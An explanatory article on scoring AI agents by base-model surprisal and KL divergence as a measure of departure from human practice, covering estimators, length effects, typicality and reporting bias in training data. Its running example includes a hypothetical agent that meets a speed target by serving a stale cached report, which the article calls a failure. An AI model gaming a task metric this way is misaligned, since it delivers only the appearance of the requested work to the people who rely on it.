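# Base-model probability as a measure of how far an AI agent departs from human practice

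## What does it mean to judge an agent against a base model?

A language model is a program that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a vast collection of web pages, books, forum threads and computer code, most of which people wrote. The result, before any training to be an assistant or an agent, is a base model. Later training, called post-training, consists of instruction tuning, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. Post-training turns a base model into an agent, a system that reads files, runs commands and pursues a task over many steps.

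Researchers sometimes use a base model to judge how closely an agent's behaviour resembles that of people, because the model learned from human writing. If the model gives an agent's action a low probability, they take the action to be atypical of people. If the agent's behaviour as a whole is far from what the model would produce, they take the agent to be far from human practice, meaning the distribution of ways people actually carry out the task.

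Researchers use base-model probability because they have no better measure of how far an agent departs from human practice. Go and chess players have recorded their games for centuries, so a researcher can count how often strong players answered a given position with a given move. Nobody has such a count for an instruction like "make this nightly report run faster". Engineers have done such jobs many thousands of times, but each on a different system and mostly without recording how.

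Suppose a company's nightly sales report takes 40 minutes to run, and an agent has to cut that to 5. The ordinary fix (A) is to add a database index, a sorted lookup table that lets the database find the rows it needs without reading all of them. Less commonly, an engineer would keep the previous totals and recompute only what has changed since (B). The agent could also save yesterday's report and serve it again tonight (C). This takes seconds, so it meets the target, but it defeats the purpose of the report because the figures are a day old.

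A, B and C are strategies, meaning plans that the agent's work carries out. Everything else about the work is wording: the choice of words, notation, format and length. An agent can add the same index with one terse command or after three pages of thinking aloud, and it follows strategy A either way.

### Surprisal and KL divergence

An agent's policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, it uses to pick its next action. Its trajectory on a task is the full sequence of observations, reasoning text and actions. Since a trajectory is mostly text, a base model can assign a probability to it.

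Such probabilities are tiny, so researchers work with surprisal, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. The unit is the nat. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, one with probability 1/10 has 2.3, and one with probability 1/1000 has 6.9. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so surprisals add up. For a text $y$ of $T$ tokens that follows a prompt $x$,

$$-\ln p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

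A long trajectory has a high surprisal simply because it is long, so anyone who estimates these scores has to decide how to correct for length.

Surprisal belongs to one piece of behaviour. To compare a whole policy $P$ with another policy $Q$, researchers use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of the agent's policy $P$ from the reference policy $Q$ is the average surprisal of the agent's behaviour under $Q$, beyond its surprisal under $P$. If people with the report job choose A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the agent always chooses B, only B contributes to the sum, and the divergence is 1 × ln(1/0.1) = ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Swapping the two policies makes the divergence infinite, because people often choose A and the agent never does. Because the order matters, Lambert warns in *Reinforcement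 Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that the common phrase "KL distance" is imprecise.

This gives two proposals for judging an agent. One is to score its actions by their probability under the base model. The other is to measure the KL divergence of its policy from the base model. They are close relatives, since

$$\text{average surprisal under } Q = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) + H(P),$$

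where $H(P)$, the entropy, is the average surprisal of the agent's choices under its own policy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. For an agent that always does the same thing the entropy is zero and the two scores coincide.

Average surprisal and divergence differ for anyone whose choices vary. Suppose the reference is a crowd of engineers who add an index 90% of the time and choose B the other 10%. An engineer who chooses in the same proportions has an average surprisal of 0.33 nats, because she picks B one time in ten. An agent that always adds an index has an average surprisal of only 0.11 nats, so by this measure it looks more human than a typical human. The divergence from the crowd is 0 for the engineer and 0.11 nats for the agent, which correctly ranks the engineer as closer to human practice.

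### What people want the scores for

One use of this comparison is to judge how human-like an agent is. In *Mini-Psych-Agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on 25 psychological tasks, run as live environments where each choice can change what comes next. Agents can therefore reach situations that no participant in the human data met, so comparing them with recorded human sequences is not enough. For each task, the researchers trained a small neural network on data from more than 500 people and used its probabilities as the human standard.

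The two scores gave different results on N-back, a memory task in which the player says whether the current item matches the one N steps earlier. A policy that ignores the items and always answers "non-match" earned an average log-probability of −0.249 nats per decision, while real participants earned −0.458, so the policy scored as more human-like than the humans. Its KL divergence, 0.249, was above the 0.042 to 0.197 that Cao and colleagues measured for agents with memory, so the divergence did distinguish it from those agents. However, calculating the divergence requires the agent's own action probabilities, which the closed model in the study did not return.

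Their standard of comparison was a network trained directly on human choices in the same task. The nightly report has no comparable data from 500 participants, which is the reason to consider a base model.

Researchers can also use base-model probability to spot solutions that a model did not have before training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RL teaches a model new reasoning or only makes it better at picking from the reasoning it already had. They took two problems from a mathematics competition, sampled 16 solutions to each from a base model and 16 from its RL-trained version, and computed each solution's perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal per token) under the base model. The perplexities of the RL-trained model's solutions fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's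 solutions, which means the base model readily produces text like them. The researchers concluded that the base model already had the reasoning. Two problems are a small sample, and the conclusion rests more on their other finding, that base models solve more problems than their RL-trained versions when both get a large number of attempts.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares solution routes instead of token probabilities, with somewhat different results. Of 3,840 responses from one RL-trained model, 487 (12.7%) followed a route that none of the base model's responses to the same question had taken. On one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the RL responses used binary search. However, a route's absence from 16 samples is weak evidence that the base model never takes it. A route that the base model takes 5% of the time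 will be missing from 16 samples about 44% of the time.

The third use, keeping an agent near known behaviour, predates today's language models. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's design for an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution over actions, for instance one that weights each action by how likely a human is to perform it, and ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal. A 0.1-quantilizer then picks at random from the best tenth of that distribution instead of taking the single best action. This raises the probability of any action at most tenfold, so an action that is bizarre by human standards stays unlikely. Taylor shows that the expected harm is at most ten times that of following the human distribution. If B ranks above A, the agent that always chooses B is a 0.1-quantilizer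 of the 90/10 crowd, and its 2.3 nats are the natural logarithm of that factor of ten.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post that builds on Taylor's paper, says that nobody knows how to write down a human distribution worth trusting. It suggests training a model on human text and giving it a prompt in which a good person is about to describe how they will do the task. This base model's continuation then stands in for what such a person would do. One weakness, which the post notes, is that the prompt also fits a person who merely believes himself to be good.

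In post-training the same wish takes the form of a penalty. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The policy may chase reward, but, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, it has to pay for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference. Lambert reports that most training on human preferences used such a penalty as of 2026, chiefly to stop the policy from degenerating into repeated text, sudden changes of language or plain nonsense.

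The reference in this penalty is most often the instruction-tuned model. A small divergence then means that the policy has stayed close to an assistant, which may or may not be close to people. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) uses KL divergence to measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model, without comparing the model to people. This distance predicts how much of its earlier skill the model loses.

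Some developers have dropped the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large reasoning projects that trained successfully without it, and adds that the penalty limits how far a faulty reward can move the policy but doesn't repair the reward. *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, an online post on why language models seem less prone to wild solutions than the game-playing systems of the 2010s, points out that the penalty limits change in the distribution over actions, although the goal is to limit change in outcomes.

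### Three claims that are easy to run together

Suppose the agent finishes, the report now runs in four minutes, and the trajectory has a very low probability under the base model. We would need further evidence to conclude that people rarely act this way, and separate evidence to conclude that the strategy is new.

The improbability of the text depends only on its tokens and the model, so anyone with access to the model can check it. But unusual wording alone can make a text improbable. In *SAGE*, Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) looked for signals that would steer RL towards reasoning the model had under-explored. Surprisal was an obvious candidate, but they found that it responds mainly to uncommon numerical expressions and rare phrasing, and that it can be high even when the underlying reasoning is unchanged. An agent that adds an ordinary index but writes its notes in an odd private shorthand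 would therefore get a high surprisal for strategy A.

An action's low probability under a base model shows that people rarely act that way only if the model's probabilities match human frequencies. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain why a good imitator's probabilities can still be misleading. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator doesn't know enough to rule out many actions that the people it imitates would never take, so it must give those actions some probability.

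Training a base model to predict people makes their divergence from the model small, but it doesn't limit how far an agent close to the model can diverge from people. Suppose people never choose C, serving yesterday's report, and a base model gives C 1% and splits the other 99% between A and B in the human proportions. The model predicts people very well, since their divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the model has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from people, because the agent chooses C 1% of the time and people never do. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that two policies can both be arbitrarily close to a third and still be infinitely far apart.

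A strategy is new when people rarely or never use its plan for the task, however the plan is worded. Rare actions alone don't make a strategy new. If the agent adds its index through an obscure tool that hardly any engineer has installed, it is still using strategy A. A new strategy can also consist entirely of ordinary actions. Serving yesterday's report takes a file copy and a small change to a schedule, both of which engineers do every day, and only the combination, applied to this report, is strange. A plan can also be missing from a base model's samples and still be familiar to people. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the base model's samples didn't include the binary search route, but binary search is standard material in introductory programming courses.

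A new strategy may also be good or bad. B is less common than A but could well be better engineering, since the database doesn't have to recompute the same sums every night. C would be a failure even if it were common.

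## How is an agent's behaviour scored against a base model?

A base model continues documents. To get a probability for what an agent did, a researcher first puts the agent's work into a document the model could be continuing, then decides which parts to score.

### Prompt, tokens and length

For the nightly report, the document could be the log of a terminal session, the instructions that the agent received, or a bug-tracker thread in which an engineer describes the slow query. After the opening of a bug-tracker thread, the model assigns most of the probability to discussion, so even the standard command for adding an index has a low probability. The same command is far more likely in a terminal log. A score therefore means little unless the researcher reports the prompt with it.

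Even one word of context can change a base model's accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small base model with RL and compared it with the original on 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The RL model consistently opened with "Alright, I have this problem". Given the same prompt, the base model often started calculating at once or continued the prompt's formatting. When the researchers forced the base model to begin with "Alright", its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%.

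After setting the prompt, the researcher adds up the surprisals of the trajectory's tokens. Each surprisal depends on all the text before it, including the agent's own earlier steps. For example, once an agent has written that it will serve last night's file again, the model gives a high probability to the command that copies that file.

Not all of the trajectory is the agent's work, since the database and the operating system wrote the replies to its commands. Let $h_t$ be everything up to step $t$. The policy $\pi$ picks the action $a_t$, and the environment $E$ returns the observation $o_{t+1}$, so the whole trajectory $\tau$ has probability

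$$p(\tau) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The environment responds the same way whichever policy is acting, so $E$ cancels when we compare two policies. The tokens of the environment's replies should stay in the context but be left out of the sum, because otherwise the score would partly measure how well the base model predicts database timings.

The remaining tokens are the ones the agent wrote. Suppose two agents add the same index with the same commands, but one first writes 400 tokens of reasoning, averaging 1 nat each. The commands contain 40 tokens of content at 1.5 nats each and 60 tokens of tool-call syntax (the brackets, quotation marks and field names that the tool requires) at 0.05 nats each.

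| Tokens counted | Agent that only acts | Agent that reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent wrote | 63 nats (0.63 per token) | 463 nats (0.93 per token) |
| Commands with their syntax | 63 nats (0.63 per token) | 63 nats (0.63 per token) |
| Content of the commands | 60 nats (1.50 per token) | 60 nats (1.50 per token) |

Counting only the commands gives both agents the same score for doing the same thing, provided that the reasoning leaves the probabilities of the commands unchanged, as the table assumes. But reasoning usually states which commands will follow, which makes them more probable. Suppose an agent decides on C, serving yesterday's report, in a sentence that scores 6 nats, and the command itself then scores only 0.2. If the researcher counts only the commands but leaves the reasoning in the context, the total is 0.2 nats, which leaves out the strange decision. The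 researcher has to count the reasoning as well or remove it from the context.

A response's total surprisal also depends on its length. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the RL model's responses averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's 3,248, so at equal surprisal per token the RL model's total would be twice as high. The usual correction is to divide the total by the number of tokens, as Yue and colleagues did to compute perplexity. But an agent can lower this average by padding its response with predictable text. Adding 1,000 tokens of boilerplate at 0.1 nats each would raise the total for the agent that reasons first from 463 to 563 nats but lower its average from 0.93 to 0.38 nats per token.

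Averaging also dilutes the surprisal of the decisions we care about. A choice with a base-model probability of about 1 in 1,100 has a surprisal of 7 nats, but it adds only 0.001 nats to an average over 6,504 tokens.

A few tokens can determine much of what a model does. Zhang and colleagues let the base model write the solutions but substituted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%, and the responses grew to almost the RL model's length. An average over all tokens can obscure these differences because it mostly covers positions where the two models would have made the same choice.

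Cao and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging over decisions. Their software reduced the agent's output to one of the permitted moves and scored only that move, so the length of the reasoning had no effect. The rules of a psychological task define what counts as a decision, but for the nightly report the researcher would have to choose whether to count every command or only the choice between A, B and C.

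### From the probability of a text to the probability of an action

A sum of token log-probabilities gives the probability of one exact text. The probability of an action $a$ is the sum over all the texts that carry it out:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ carries out } a} p(y \mid x).$$

Scoring an agent's exact text can rank two strategies in the opposite order from scoring the strategies themselves. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 90% to strategy A, adding an index, and 10% to strategy B, recomputing only what has changed. Engineers name indexes in many different ways, so suppose A's probability is spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, while all of B's falls on one standard command. Each wording of A then has a probability of 0.0009 and a surprisal of 7.0 nats, against 2.3 nats for B. Scored by its text, an agent that chooses A looks much more unusual than one that chooses B, although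 the model gives A nine times the probability.

If the model reasons before it acts, we also have to sum over the reasoning. Writing $z$ for a reasoning trace,

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, z).$$

The action's probability is a sum over all possible traces, which are too many to list, and the agent's trajectory contains only one. That trace still gives a bound, because a sum of probabilities is at least as large as any of its terms. The action's surprisal is therefore at most the total surprisal of the text. A low total means that the model assigns the action a high probability, but a high total doesn't show that the action is unlikely, and every long trajectory has a high total.

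A researcher can estimate the sum directly by sampling many continuations of the prompt from the base model, labelling what each one does, and counting. If the labels are right, differences in wording don't affect the result. The method is weakest for rare actions, which are the ones we want to identify. An action with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples, and each sample is a full attempt at the task. A researcher can instead draw reasoning traces from another model and weight each one by how much more or less likely the base model is to produce it than the other model is. But over thousands of tokens, these weights differ so much that a few traces can dominate the estimate.

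When people choose from a short list, there is an easier way. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used language models to predict human choices in games such as bargaining, where a player accepts or rejects an offer. After the history of the game they appended the beginning of a record in JSON, a common data format, which broke off exactly where the decision belonged. They read off the probability of each permitted decision as the next token, then divided by the total for all of them:

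$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{p(\text{accept})}{p(\text{accept}) + p(\text{reject})}.$$

This method needs no sampling because the list of options is complete, each option has one agreed wording, and the model answers without reasoning first. It also depends heavily on the format. With the unfinished record, the permitted decisions together received about 90% of the probability. When Shapira and colleagues replaced the record with an unstructured ending, that share dropped below 10%. Dividing by the permitted decisions' total would still have produced a percentage, but one that ignored over 90% of the model's probability. They therefore left out any pair of models in which either gave the permitted decisions less than 80% on average.

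No such list exists for the nightly report. A researcher could write one and ask the base model to pick A, B or C, but the list would leave out every fix the researcher hadn't thought of. It would also show C to a model that might never have produced it, so the probability of picking C from the list may be far from the probability of producing C without it.

### Estimating the KL divergence

The KL divergence of an agent's policy $P$ from a base model $Q$ is a sum over every text the agent could write. There are infinitely many, and Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain that for neural language models nobody can expect to compute the sum exactly. Researchers estimate it instead. They run the agent $M$ times, take the log-probability of each text under the agent's own policy, subtract its log-probability under the base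 model, and average:

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left[\ln P(y^{(m)} \mid x) - \ln Q(y^{(m)} \mid x)\right].$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but it can be very noisy. Suppose an agent picks A 95% of the time and B 5%, while the base model assigns them probabilities of 90% and 10%. The true divergence is 0.017 nats. Each run where the agent picks A contributes 0.054 to the estimate, and each run where it picks B contributes −0.69. A small sample with one more B than expected gives a negative estimate, even though the true divergence cannot be negative.

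Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a note that many RL programmers follow, compares the simple estimate with two alternatives. With $r = Q(y)/P(y)$ for a text drawn from $P$, they are

$$k_1 = -\ln r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln r)^2, \qquad k_3 = (r - 1) - \ln r.$$

The extra term in $k_3$, $r-1$, averages to zero, so $k_3$ stays unbiased. The estimate is also never negative. In the example, a run with A now contributes 0.0014 and a run with B contributes 0.31, and the average over runs is still 0.017.

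Schulman tested the three estimators on two bell curves. When the curves were a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the spread of single $k_1$ values was 20 times the true divergence, and the spread for $k_2$ and $k_3$ was 1.42 times. When the curves were a full standard deviation apart, the gap between $k_1$ and $k_3$ was much smaller, with spreads of 2 and 1.7 times the true divergence, and the average of $k_2$ was off by 25%. He concluded that $k_3$ appeared strictly better than $k_2$.

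On real language models, however, $k_3$ can be much worse than $k_1$. Amini and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews and measured its divergence from the original model. $k_1$ gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while $k_3$ gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The trained model still occasionally wrote a negative review, and $r$ is enormous for such a text because the original model gave it a far higher probability than the trained model did. The same problem may arise for an agent whose training has moved it far from its base model.

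Their own remedy is to use more of what the models compute anyway. At every position both models produce probabilities for the entire vocabulary, but the simple estimate uses only those of the token that the agent happened to pick. Amini and colleagues calculate the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position, then add these up along the text:

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\sum_{v} P(v \mid x, y^{(m)}_{<t}) \ln \frac{P(v \mid x, y^{(m)}_{<t})}{Q(v \mid x, y^{(m)}_{<t})},$$

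where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. This estimate is also unbiased, can't be negative, and is never noisier than the simple one. In their test the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11.

All of these estimates need text that the agent itself wrote. According to PyTorch's documentation for one implementation of $k_3$, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the result estimates neither KL divergence if the tokens come from any other source. A researcher therefore can't get an agent's divergence by running human transcripts, or logs from an older version of the agent, through the same formula.

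The KL divergence between the agent's distribution $P$ and the base model's distribution $Q$ can be measured in two directions. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$, called the reverse KL in RL, averages over what the agent does and is large when the agent does things the base model considers unlikely. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$, the forward KL, averages over what the base model does and is large when the agent has stopped doing things the base model still does. If the base model splits 90/10 between A and B and an agent picks A 99.9% of the time, the reverse KL is 0.10 nats and the forward KL is 0.37. The forward KL shows more clearly that the agent has nearly given up B, but estimating it requires running the base model on the task.

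Published KL figures differ in direction. The usual training penalty is the reverse KL, but the formula Lambert gives for Shenfeld and colleagues' result on forgetting is a forward KL, with the original model first.

Reported divergences also differ in whether they are totals or averages. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comedy of Estimators* that researchers commonly estimate the divergence between whole texts by summing token-level estimates, so it grows with length, as surprisal does. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of 3,248 tokens has a divergence of 32 nats and one of 6,504 tokens has 65. The 6.76 nats in Amini and colleagues' experiment are a total for a whole review, while Cao and colleagues' values of around 0.2 are averages per decision, so we can't tell from these numbers which model had moved further.

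### Which model is the reference?

A reported divergence "from the base model" may not involve a base model. Lambert describes the reference as usually an instruction-tuned model, but also mentions earlier RL checkpoints. Shah and colleagues say they used the initial base model as the reference in every experiment, but two of their starting models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, had already been instruction-tuned. Yue and colleagues likewise compared one RL-trained programming model with a "base" that was instruction-tuned. In such papers, "base" means the model before the round of training being studied. That makes sense for studying what RL changed, but the divergence leaves out the earlier changes from instruction tuning.

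Many recent training runs use no reference policy. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and that the training recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 include neither a penalty nor a reference policy. His own group tried a small penalty while training TMax, an agent that works in a terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets it to zero. He explains that in long tasks with many tool calls, the more pressing problem is a mismatch between the policy being trained and the slightly different copy that generates its attempts, and developers now apply their constraints to that mismatch.

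Without a divergence penalty, the training objective does not explicitly keep the agent near its starting point, so its divergence from a base model has to be measured. The divergence can still be logged during such a run. Lambert shows a log from one that started directly from a base model with the penalty set to zero, in which the divergence rose and then fluctuated.

Even when a run includes a penalty, training may not reduce the divergence as intended. Shah and colleagues point out that an estimate can be right on average while its gradient, the direction in which it moves the model, is wrong. If a programmer adds $k_1$ directly to the quantity that training minimises, its gradient averages exactly zero, so it adds noise without systematically moving the model towards the reference. Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward gives the correct gradient. In their experiments on mathematics problems,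 adding $k_1$ to the minimised quantity made training unstable, and using $k_3$ in the reward made training collapse.

### Why the most probable behaviour is not typical

Even if the prompt, tokens and reference are well chosen and the base model's probabilities match human practice perfectly, the agent that always adds an index would score as more human than people do, and the gap would grow with the number of jobs.

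Take 100 report jobs with the same 90/10 split between A and B, each choice independent of the others. An agent that always chooses A has a log-probability of

$$100 \ln 0.9 = -10.5 \text{ nats}.$$

Someone who chooses A 90 times and B 10 times, in some particular order, has

$$90 \ln 0.9 + 10 \ln 0.1 = -32.5 \text{ nats}.$$

The agent's sequence is the most probable one and scores 22 nats higher than the ordinary sequence. Yet its probability is $0.9^{100}$, so only about one person in 38,000 would produce it. Any particular sequence with ten Bs is much less likely, but there are 17 trillion of them, and together they account for 13% of people. This is why repetitive agents outscored people in Cao and colleagues' tasks.

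Zhang and colleagues tested a method that favours probable text. It raises the base model's probability for each complete response to the fourth power and rescales, which makes likely responses likelier. Applied to the 90/10 choices, it would give A a probability of 99.98%, and 100 As in a row would occur 98% of the time. On the AIME problems, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Some of this may be because the method samples only approximately. But on an easier set of problems, the method raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points.

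To see which sequences are typical, consider the average surprisal per choice. For $n$ independent choices from a distribution $P$ with entropy $H$, the law of large numbers gives

$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\to\; H.$$

The typical set consists of the sequences whose average surprisal is within a small margin of $H$. For large $n$, it contains almost all the probability and has roughly $e^{nH}$ members, each with probability roughly $e^{-nH}$. The most probable sequence usually lies outside it.

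In the example $H$ is 0.325 nats, so 100 choices have an expected surprisal of 32.5 nats. Each B in place of an A adds $\ln 9$, or 2.2 nats. The number of Bs has a standard deviation of 3, so the surprisal has a standard deviation of 6.6 nats. The range within two standard deviations of the mean is 19.3 to 45.7 nats, or 4 to 16 Bs. About 97% of people fall in this range, although only about one in a trillion of the possible sequences do. The agent that always chooses A has a surprisal of 10.5 nats, more than three standard deviations below the mean.

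One way to judge an agent's score is a two-sided test. The base model continues the same prompt many times, and the evaluator scores each continuation exactly as the agent's trajectory was scored, then takes the range covering the middle 95% of those scores. A score above the range means the agent does things the base model rarely does, while a score below it means the agent is more predictable than the model. If human transcripts of the task exist, their scores are a better comparison, because the base model's samples only show what is typical of the model.

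The lower side of the perplexity range matters for agents trained by RL. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) looked at 16 solutions per problem across several benchmarks and reports that the model's responses had lower and lower perplexity under the base model as RL training went on. Yue and colleagues' RL solutions lay in the lower part of the base model's range, so one such solution could pass the test, but a whole set might not. Sixteen independent samples from the base model would all fall below its median perplexity only about once in 65,000 tries.

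The test also misses some departures from human practice. An agent that chooses A 90 times and then B ten times in a row passes, although hardly anyone works like that. If the base model gave B and C the same probability, an agent could swap every B for a C without changing its score. A researcher can also learn almost nothing about an agent's predictability from a single choice. Choosing A once has a surprisal of 0.11 nats, and 90% of people do the same. To find out that an agent always adds an index, the researcher needs to see its choices on many reports.

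## What does pretraining text record about how people act?

A base model learns how often one piece of text follows another in its training documents. Its probabilities would match human practice only if those documents contained each way of doing a job as often as people actually do it that way. But most people write about very little of what they do, and they leave out whatever seems obvious or is hard to put into words. What they do write enters the training data only if the model's developers can collect it and it passes their filters.

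Let $w(a)$ be the average amount of text that ends up in the training data each time someone does $a$. If people choose $a$ with probability $p(a)$, its share of the text is

$$q(a) = \frac{p(a)\,w(a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,w(b)}.$$

If $w$ is the same for every action, it cancels, and each action's share of the text matches its share in practice. For the nightly report, we assumed that 90% of engineers add an index (A) and 10% recompute only what has changed (B). Few people would write a blog post about adding an index, so suppose engineers write about B ten times as often per job. B then makes up 53% of the text. A model that learned this text perfectly would give B a surprisal of 0.64 nats, instead of the 2.3 nats that matches practice, and B would look slightly more typical than A even though fewer engineers do it.

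### What people choose to write about

Researchers call this distortion reporting bias. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured it by counting phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time".

They also compared crashes in the United States in 2006 with mentions of crashes in the web text. Dividing one by the other gives a rough estimate of $w$:

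| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

A plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash, a difference of 9.8 nats of surprisal. The estimate is crude, since people also write about crashes in other years, in other countries and in novels. Even if it were ten times too high, the distortion would still be 7.5 nats.

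Gordon and Van Durme argue that the bias arises because people try to tell others what is informative and interesting, and leave out what the listener already knows or can infer. People also write more about success than failure. "Won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

A language model might correct for some of this, because it combines evidence from many contexts. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) tested three models on actions ranging from breathing to being murdered, using US statistics to estimate how often each happens in a lifetime. The KL divergence between the real frequencies and raw phrase counts was 2.94. For the models it was higher, at 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2. The models did better than the counts on some everyday actions, such as eating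 and blinking, but exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text did.

These models are old and small, and two of them fill in blanks instead of continuing a text. Shwartz and Choi also took each action's highest score across several sentence templates, so the scores aren't true probabilities. However, *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found a similar pattern for colour. The colours that models predicted for objects were closer to those in the biased text than to those people perceive, and on average the models amplified the bias by 5 to 6%.

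### Steps and skills that people leave out

People also leave things out of the accounts they do write. Most routine activities have a stock sequence of steps, which researchers call a script, and writers can skip most of the steps because readers fill them in. As Gordon and Van Durme point out, nobody writes "I paid for the book and then I owned it". An engineer who posts "I added an index and the report now takes four minutes" doesn't mention that she connected to the database, checked that she was working on the test copy, and ran the report twice to be sure.

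This can distort an agent's score in either direction. Ordinary work can look improbable if the agent writes out every routine step, because human accounts seldom include those steps. An agent that skips the check on the test copy may look normal, because human accounts leave it out too.

More training data may not solve the problem. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines image captions, where people rarely say when one thing happens relative to another. Only about 0.2% of captions are useful for learning such temporal relations, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. Colours are also easier to learn, because black looks roughly the same on shoes as on a horse, while a scene before a game looks very different from a scene before an exam.

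Text also omits what people know but can't describe, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. An experienced engineer may look at a slow query and immediately suspect one line, but she may be unable to explain why. Her written account then includes the diagnosis but not the skill that produced it.

Some unstated knowledge can still be recovered from text. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least daily, and "I forgot to back up the table" suggests that backing it up is normal. Gordon and Schubert used simple textual patterns to collect estimates of how often ordinary events happen. *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions* (Weir, Poliak and Van Durme) tested whether language models had learned people's unstated assumptions about everyday things. Shwartz and Choi describe the results as reasonably good, though better for what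 things are and do than for how they look.

These results concern shared assumptions, which are easier to infer from text than an engineer's skill is. Models can also miss what a sentence implies. Shwartz and Choi tried to help models choose between possible causes and effects by adding sentences in which an expected result fails to happen, such as a cook cutting onions whose eyes didn't water. This usually lowered accuracy. The models connected onions with watering eyes but weren't sensitive to the negation.

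### Who writes, and which pages survive filtering

People who write online are an uneven sample of the people who do the work. English made up 42.08% of a 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, followed by Russian at 6.48%, according to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025). A few websites can also dominate a collection. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues examined OpenWebText, a copy of the GPT-2 training set made from pages popular on Reddit. They found that 1% of its websites supplied 75% of the documents, and that the largest sources were British and American news outlets.

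Developers then filter the text they collect, since much of the web is boilerplate, spam or stray code. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3, a classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and OpenWebText from random web pages. When they applied it to articles from US high school newspapers, those from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, although school and area characteristics explained only 14% of the variation in scores.

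How the filter scores style matters more for our purpose. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, a first- or second-person pronoun lowered the score by 5 percentage points, while doubling the length raised it by 9. The filter therefore gives lower scores to sentences like "I tried an index and it didn't help", which are direct evidence of what somebody did. Reliable and unreliable news sites received similar scores, so the filter didn't select for accuracy either.

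GPT-3 dates from 2020, and other developers use different filters, so these exact preferences may not apply to other models. But filtering is still common. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open model with public training data, describes a final stage of pretraining that uses more strictly filtered web pages than the first stage.

### What different kinds of document show

The kind of document also affects what a model can learn about practice. Manuals and advice describe what people should do. A database manual might recommend measuring a query before changing anything, and a model that learned from manuals would assign a high probability to the engineer doing so, whether or not most engineers do.

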